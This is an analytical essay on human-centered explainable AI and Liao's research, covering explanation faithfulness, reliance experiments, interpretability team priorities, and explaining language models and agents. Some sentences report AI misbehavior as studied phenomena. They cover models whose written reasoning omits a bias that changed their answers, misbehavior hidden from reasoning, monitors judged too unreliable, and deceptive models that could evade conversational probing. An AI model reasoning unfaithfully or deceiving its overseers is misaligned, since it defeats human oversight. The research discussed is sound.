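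Keeping an explanation readable also limits how faithful it can be. In a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a talk by Ulrike Luxburg on SHAP and its extensions, which can recover a model exactly if they include every interaction between features that the model uses. A simple model uses few interactions, but 30 features can form more than a billion combinations, and an exact account of a model that used most of them would be useless to a reader. A short list of weights averages over these interactions. Readable explanations of complex models therefore have to lose some detail, which supports Liao's view that somebody has to decide what a given person can do without.

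Luxburg also warns about who makes that decision. A lender that has refused a loan may not want to reveal why. Because explanation methods disagree, the lender can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that tells an applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less. The bank withholds a second explanation, that the application would have succeeded if the applicant were a man. Both explanations are true of the model, and giving more weight to comprehensibility would not reveal the second.

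Martens and colleagues agree with Liao that a good explanation depends on the goal, the person and the context. They list unfaithfulness as one of several causes of harm, since an accurate explanation can still be irrelevant or too detailed for its recipient.

### Explanations and reliance

Liao's own experiments show that explanations can fail to help people judge when to trust a model, even though people often expect them to. In a 2020 study with Yunfeng Zhang and Rachel Bellamy, showing people the model's confidence in a prediction helped them judge this, but showing how much each feature contributed did not. Knowing better when to trust the model was also not enough to make people's decisions more accurate.

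The earlier doctor example helps explain that last result. The pair reached 87 because the doctor was right in 70% of the cases where they rejected the model's answer. If the doctor could correct only one in ten of the model's mistakes, the total would fall to 79, slightly worse than the model alone. Knowing when to doubt a model helps little if the person doesn't have a better answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy likewise suggested that improvement may depend on whether people have knowledge the model lacks.

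In 2022, Liao and colleagues cited this study to support making uncertainty a separate criterion. They also noted that a common test of explanations, asking people to predict the model's output, can't show whether an explanation communicates uncertainty. This is a good argument against judging explanations on faithfulness alone, but it doesn't justify accepting less faithful explanations, because adding an accurate confidence figure doesn't make an explanation less accurate.

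Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between the presence of explanations and how well people and AI performed together. In one of them, by Bansal and others, people given explanations tended to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. This supports the technical critics, because it shows that acceptance proves little. But it also poses a problem for them, because people could respond to a formally correct explanation in the same way.

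Hullman questions how researchers measure success in such studies. They often define appropriate reliance as following an AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Under this definition, a person who follows the AI because they correctly judge that it is more likely to be right would count as relying on it too much if it turned out to be wrong. Hullman's post does not name Liao. In 2022 Liao and colleagues described the aim as knowing not to rely on the AI when it is *likely* to err, which avoids this problem, but the problem remains in experiments that score each decision by its outcome.

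### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behavior. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that it can find things that standard XAI methods overlook. Rabiza's examples include work at OpenAI in which researchers worked out how part of an image model detects curves, then tried to build the same procedure by hand in a new network. If the copy works, that is evidence for the explanation, whether or not any user finds it convincing.

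People's purposes affect what counts as an explanation even when the explanation is mechanistic. According to Rabiza, practical considerations and stakeholders' interests determine how detailed a mechanistic explanation is. Such an explanation may also be useless to most of the people Liao has in mind.

The leading laboratories have recently become less ambitious about complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (December 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had, as its main long-term aim, sought to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety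 within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or catching misbehavior that its written reasoning does not reveal.

Both teams now choose what to explain partly based on what someone needs to do with the answer. This is close to Liao's starting point, though the teams have safety researchers in mind, and Lindsey gives safety reasons for the change. The change doesn't support accepting false explanations, because an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real computer system needs an accurate answer, much as an auditor does.

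Lindsey also reports that translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The translations are far easier to read than the activity itself, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether they are accurate.

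## Whether user-centered explanation can scale to language models and agents

Liao's hospital project involved one system, one type of prediction and nine clinicians to question. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can help with a tax form, a poem and a computer program on the same afternoon. The objection that her approach can't stretch that far combines three claims:

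- Studying users in every setting costs too much.
- A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list in advance.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks through long chains of their own actions, do too much for any one explanation to cover.

Liao and her co-authors concede much about cost and unlisted uses. The point about agents comes mostly from researchers who criticize XAI methods in general, not her work.

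### The 2023 roadmap

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2023) sets out a roadmap for LLM transparency. It offers open questions more than a method.

Earlier XAI research mostly dealt with models that had a fixed kind of input and output, such as a credit score. A language model accepts almost any text, and even its developers can't fully predict what it can do without testing it. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Companies often keep the training data and the model's internals secret. The product may also combine several models with a search engine and filters, so an explanation of one model would not explain the product. LIME works by approximating a model with a simple formula, which is hard to do when the model writes whole paragraphs.

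Different groups need to understand different things about all this.

| Group | What they need to understand |
|---|---|
| Model developers | How the model behaves on different tasks, so that they can fix faults and decide whether to release it |
| People building applications | What the model can and can't do, whether to use it and how to adapt it |
| End users | When to rely on the application and how to control it |
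| People affected by the output | What they can do about a mistaken or harmful result |
| Regulators and auditors | How the company developed the model and how it works inside |

The groups overlap, since a novelist who experiments with prompts is partly a developer and partly an end user. An article written with a model's help has a writer, readers and perhaps a person it describes, all with different concerns.

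Liao and Vaughan acknowledge that documentation writers cannot anticipate every use of a language model. They suggest letting people probe the model with their own data and test their own hunches about it. This would avoid the need for a complete list of uses, but it moves work from the designer to the user. They also warn that transparency can burden users, especially those without technical training. Users who don't know what might go wrong will get little from a tool that lets them test for it.

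The roadmap then covers four established ways to make a model understandable. One is model reporting, in which developers publish a standard description of a model's purpose, training data and performance. For language models, companies often show sample prompts and answers instead, and they can choose flattering ones.

Another approach is to publish test results. More than 400 researchers contributed to BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. Liao and Vaughan ask who is supposed to use such results, and for what. Scores for the underlying model may help a company decide whether to build a search engine on it, but an auditor can learn little from them about the finished search engine, because the company may have adapted the model.

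Liao and Vaughan's strongest warning is about explanations. People already ask language models why they gave an answer and accept the reply as an explanation. Liao and Vaughan cite an example from earlier tests of GPT-4, in which a user asked for a Portuguese translation of "The doctor is here." The model used the masculine noun and explained that masculine is usually the default. It then listed teacher among the professions whose default is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine noun and again explained that masculine is the default. Either explanation looks reasonable to someone who sees only one of the sessions.

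The step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering has the same problem. Liao and Vaughan cite a study in which a bias added to the prompt changed the model's answers but was consistently missing from its written reasoning. They say any good explanation must be reasonably faithful as well as understandable and useful, which puts Liao closer to her technical critics than her work on contextualized evaluation did. They still expect debugging to need more faithfulness than a low-stakes use.

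The last approach is to tell people how uncertain a model is. Language models calculate a probability for each word, but it can be low simply because a correct answer has many synonyms. In an earlier study with 30 programmers, Liao, Vaughan and others compared two ways of highlighting code that a model had suggested. Highlighting the parts programmers were most likely to edit helped them work more efficiently, while highlighting the parts to which the model gave the lowest probability did little. This is good evidence for starting from users, since the model's probabilities were easier to get but less useful to the programmers.

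### Taking up the roadmap's questions

The roadmap consists mostly of questions, so researchers can work on its topics without accepting or rejecting it. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) built an auditing tool of the kind the roadmap calls for, with separate profiles for technical experts, subject experts and compliance officers. They credit Liao's question-driven design with the idea of arranging results around auditors' questions. They also draw on it for the claim that users want to know whether to trust a particular output, while most tools explain how the model works. Liao's 2020 interviews support that claim only weakly, because questions about performance often ranked last.

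Lucas and colleagues based the three profiles on the European Union's AI Act and an American risk-management framework, which takes less work than interviewing auditors. They confirmed that the tool calculates its 18 metrics correctly by comparing them with standard software, but a compliance officer might still misread the scores.

Ehsan and Riedl think language models strengthen the case for a human-centered approach. They argue that opening the "black box" is less and less feasible, particularly for users without technical training, so XAI should expect less from it. That is a good reply to people who would rather study the model's internals, but it doesn't make user studies any cheaper. Sun's technical work on language processing, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also concludes that no single form of explanation or measure of quality suits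 every task. Sun wants explanations to be faithful as well as to help users reach their goals.

### What it costs to ask people

In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) judge tests of language models by two kinds of realism: how closely the test resembles the situation in which people will use the model, and how well it measures what those people need. More realistic tests usually cost more.

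Their example is a model that summarizes old emails and chats to help someone write the next message. A cheap test compares the model's summaries with reference summaries, such as the highlights journalists write for news articles, but it doesn't reflect how people would use the model or what they need from it. Paying people to rate the summaries' fluency captures more of this, but raters who don't know what a summary is for can't judge whether it helps with a reply. Describing the situation to them first would make the ratings more realistic. Watching people use the model for their own messages is the most realistic test and the most expensive.

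Liao and Xiao want resource-intensive studies to shape less demanding ones. For example, a field study might show that people need summaries that help them decide what to write, and researchers could then design a rating scale for that quality and check it against the field data. Liao and Xiao accept less demanding tests alone for early academic work on a new algorithm, but call it irresponsible for an organization to rely only on them when releasing a model widely.

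The effort this saves depends on how many applications one field study can represent. Liao and Xiao leave open how broad a "use case" should be. With narrow categories, teams need almost as many studies as before, while broad ones remove the details that made the tests realistic. Simulated users are a possible compromise, provided researchers check them against real ones. Microsoft lists Liao as a co-author of KnowSim, a project that evaluates AI assistants with simulated users who learn.

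Some studies of real users are fairly cheap. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on whether a language model should express uncertainty. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, whose answers the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

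| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people were less likely to agree with it and more likely to be right. In a further analysis, the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Even so, people who saw the hedges did no better than people without the AI, most of whom searched the internet.

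The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. A real system would ideally hedge when it is likely to be wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), which cites the experiment, examines whether models can do that.

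Kim, Liao and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters and that companies should test it with users before release. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects than first-person ones, and most were not significant. But when the researchers compared the two kinds directly, the only significant difference in their table was in people's willingness to use the system. If such small changes do matter, companies will have a lot to test. The researchers paid 404 participants $5 each, about $2,000 in total, and collected the data in two weeks. A company choosing a phrase for millions of users can afford that, but an online panel can't replace nine clinicians who know how a hospital works.

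In a follow-up, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, again including Liao, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. They then ran an experiment with 308 participants, varying whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with supporting details and whether it had links to sources. They called the supporting details explanations, although the details gave reasons for the answer and were not presented as showing how the model had reached it.

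Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this result is less certain because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is a problem for anyone hoping that users will keep questioning the model. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of what happens when the model asks the clarifying questions, cites both experiments.

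### Explanation by conversation

If designers can't list every question a user might ask, perhaps the model can work out what each person needs to know. Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They define "agentic interpretability" as a multi-turn conversation in which the model tracks what the user understands and offers help without being asked. In one imagined case, a chess model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, so it sets puzzles that lead the player toward an unfamiliar idea.

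The roadmap had also asked for interactive explanations suited to the recipient, and this proposal would remove the need for a fixed list. But it relies on the model's account of itself, which Liao and Vaughan had warned about. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same objection to agentic interpretability. Tailoring could make the problem worse, since a model that tracks a user's beliefs can produce explanations that fit those beliefs, true or not.

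The paper also points out that two people who ask different follow-up questions may get different explanations, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or compare methods. Been Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check, and judging the method by practical results such as faster debugging.

They also accept that a conversation may miss important behavior in a deceptive model, and consider direct inspection better suited to high-stakes safety work. They suggest that researchers alter the model's internals while talking to it and see whether its explanations match the changes. This would be useful in a laboratory, but most chatbot users have no access to the model's internals.

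An interface from the MIT Media Lab gives ordinary users some of that access. *Neural Transparency* (2025) is for people who create personal chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behavior. The researchers chose traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, they recorded how the model's internal activity differed between prompts that brought out the trait and prompts that brought out its opposite. When a user writes a system prompt, the interface measures how strongly the model's activity matches each of these patterns and shows the results in a circular diagram before the user starts chatting.

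In an online study, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze. According to MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), they overestimated good traits and underestimated potentially harmful ones such as sycophancy. These mistakes show why people might need help, but they don't show that the diagram corrects them. The researchers measured the mistakes against the model's internal scores, so the finding depends on how well those scores predict what the chatbot does. They also chose the traits in advance, so someone worried about a different trait has the same problem as the art historians whose questions were missing from Liao's list.

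### When the system acts

The roadmap briefly considers a model that buys something through a shopping service. To explain the purchase, a company might have to say what the service offered and at what price, and how the model came to request that product. An agent may do much more before buying anything, such as making a plan, searching several sites, changing the plan and consulting other agents.

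Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, observe that XAI research has focused mainly on individual predictions for the past decade. Raza, Radwan and colleagues, in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, survey XAI methods and find that those made for single predictions work poorly for agents. They see major gaps in communicating uncertainty and in tracing a result to one of several agents. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, want explanations of the whole system, including which tools it used and how the results affected what it did next. All three works criticize methods, but their criticism also applies to the Question Bank because many of its questions lead designers to those methods.

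Explaining every step is not a good solution. If an agent takes 20 steps, and each explanation independently has a 95% chance of being accurate, the chance that the whole account is accurate is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Few people would read it all, either. Somebody has to choose which steps to explain, and the choice depends on the reader. A traveler whose agent booked the wrong flight wants to find the mistake, while one about to approve a booking wants to know whether they can cancel it. Liao's approach is suited to making that choice, even though her list was not written for agents.

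Early signs suggest that asking users still works for language models and agents. In *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners about how existing debugging tools failed them, then designed a tool to help people find and correct failures in groups of cooperating agents. But debugging is a fairly well-defined purpose. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) studied early builders of such systems and say that transparency is still poorly defined for them.

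The program of CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, included a workshop on human-centered XAI for agents. Its organizers argued that users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks, and why a response takes time. They conceded that even their expanded frameworks "struggle with these new demands".

The 2026 workshop was the sixth in a series that Liao helped to start. She co-organized *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI* in 2021 with Ehsan, Mara and colleagues, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* in 2022 with Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues. She did not co-write the workshop papers by Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2023) or Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024, 2025), so her early role is no reason to attribute the 2026 concession to her. The 2026 organizers still shared her starting point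 that making AI explainable requires knowing who needs an explanation and why.
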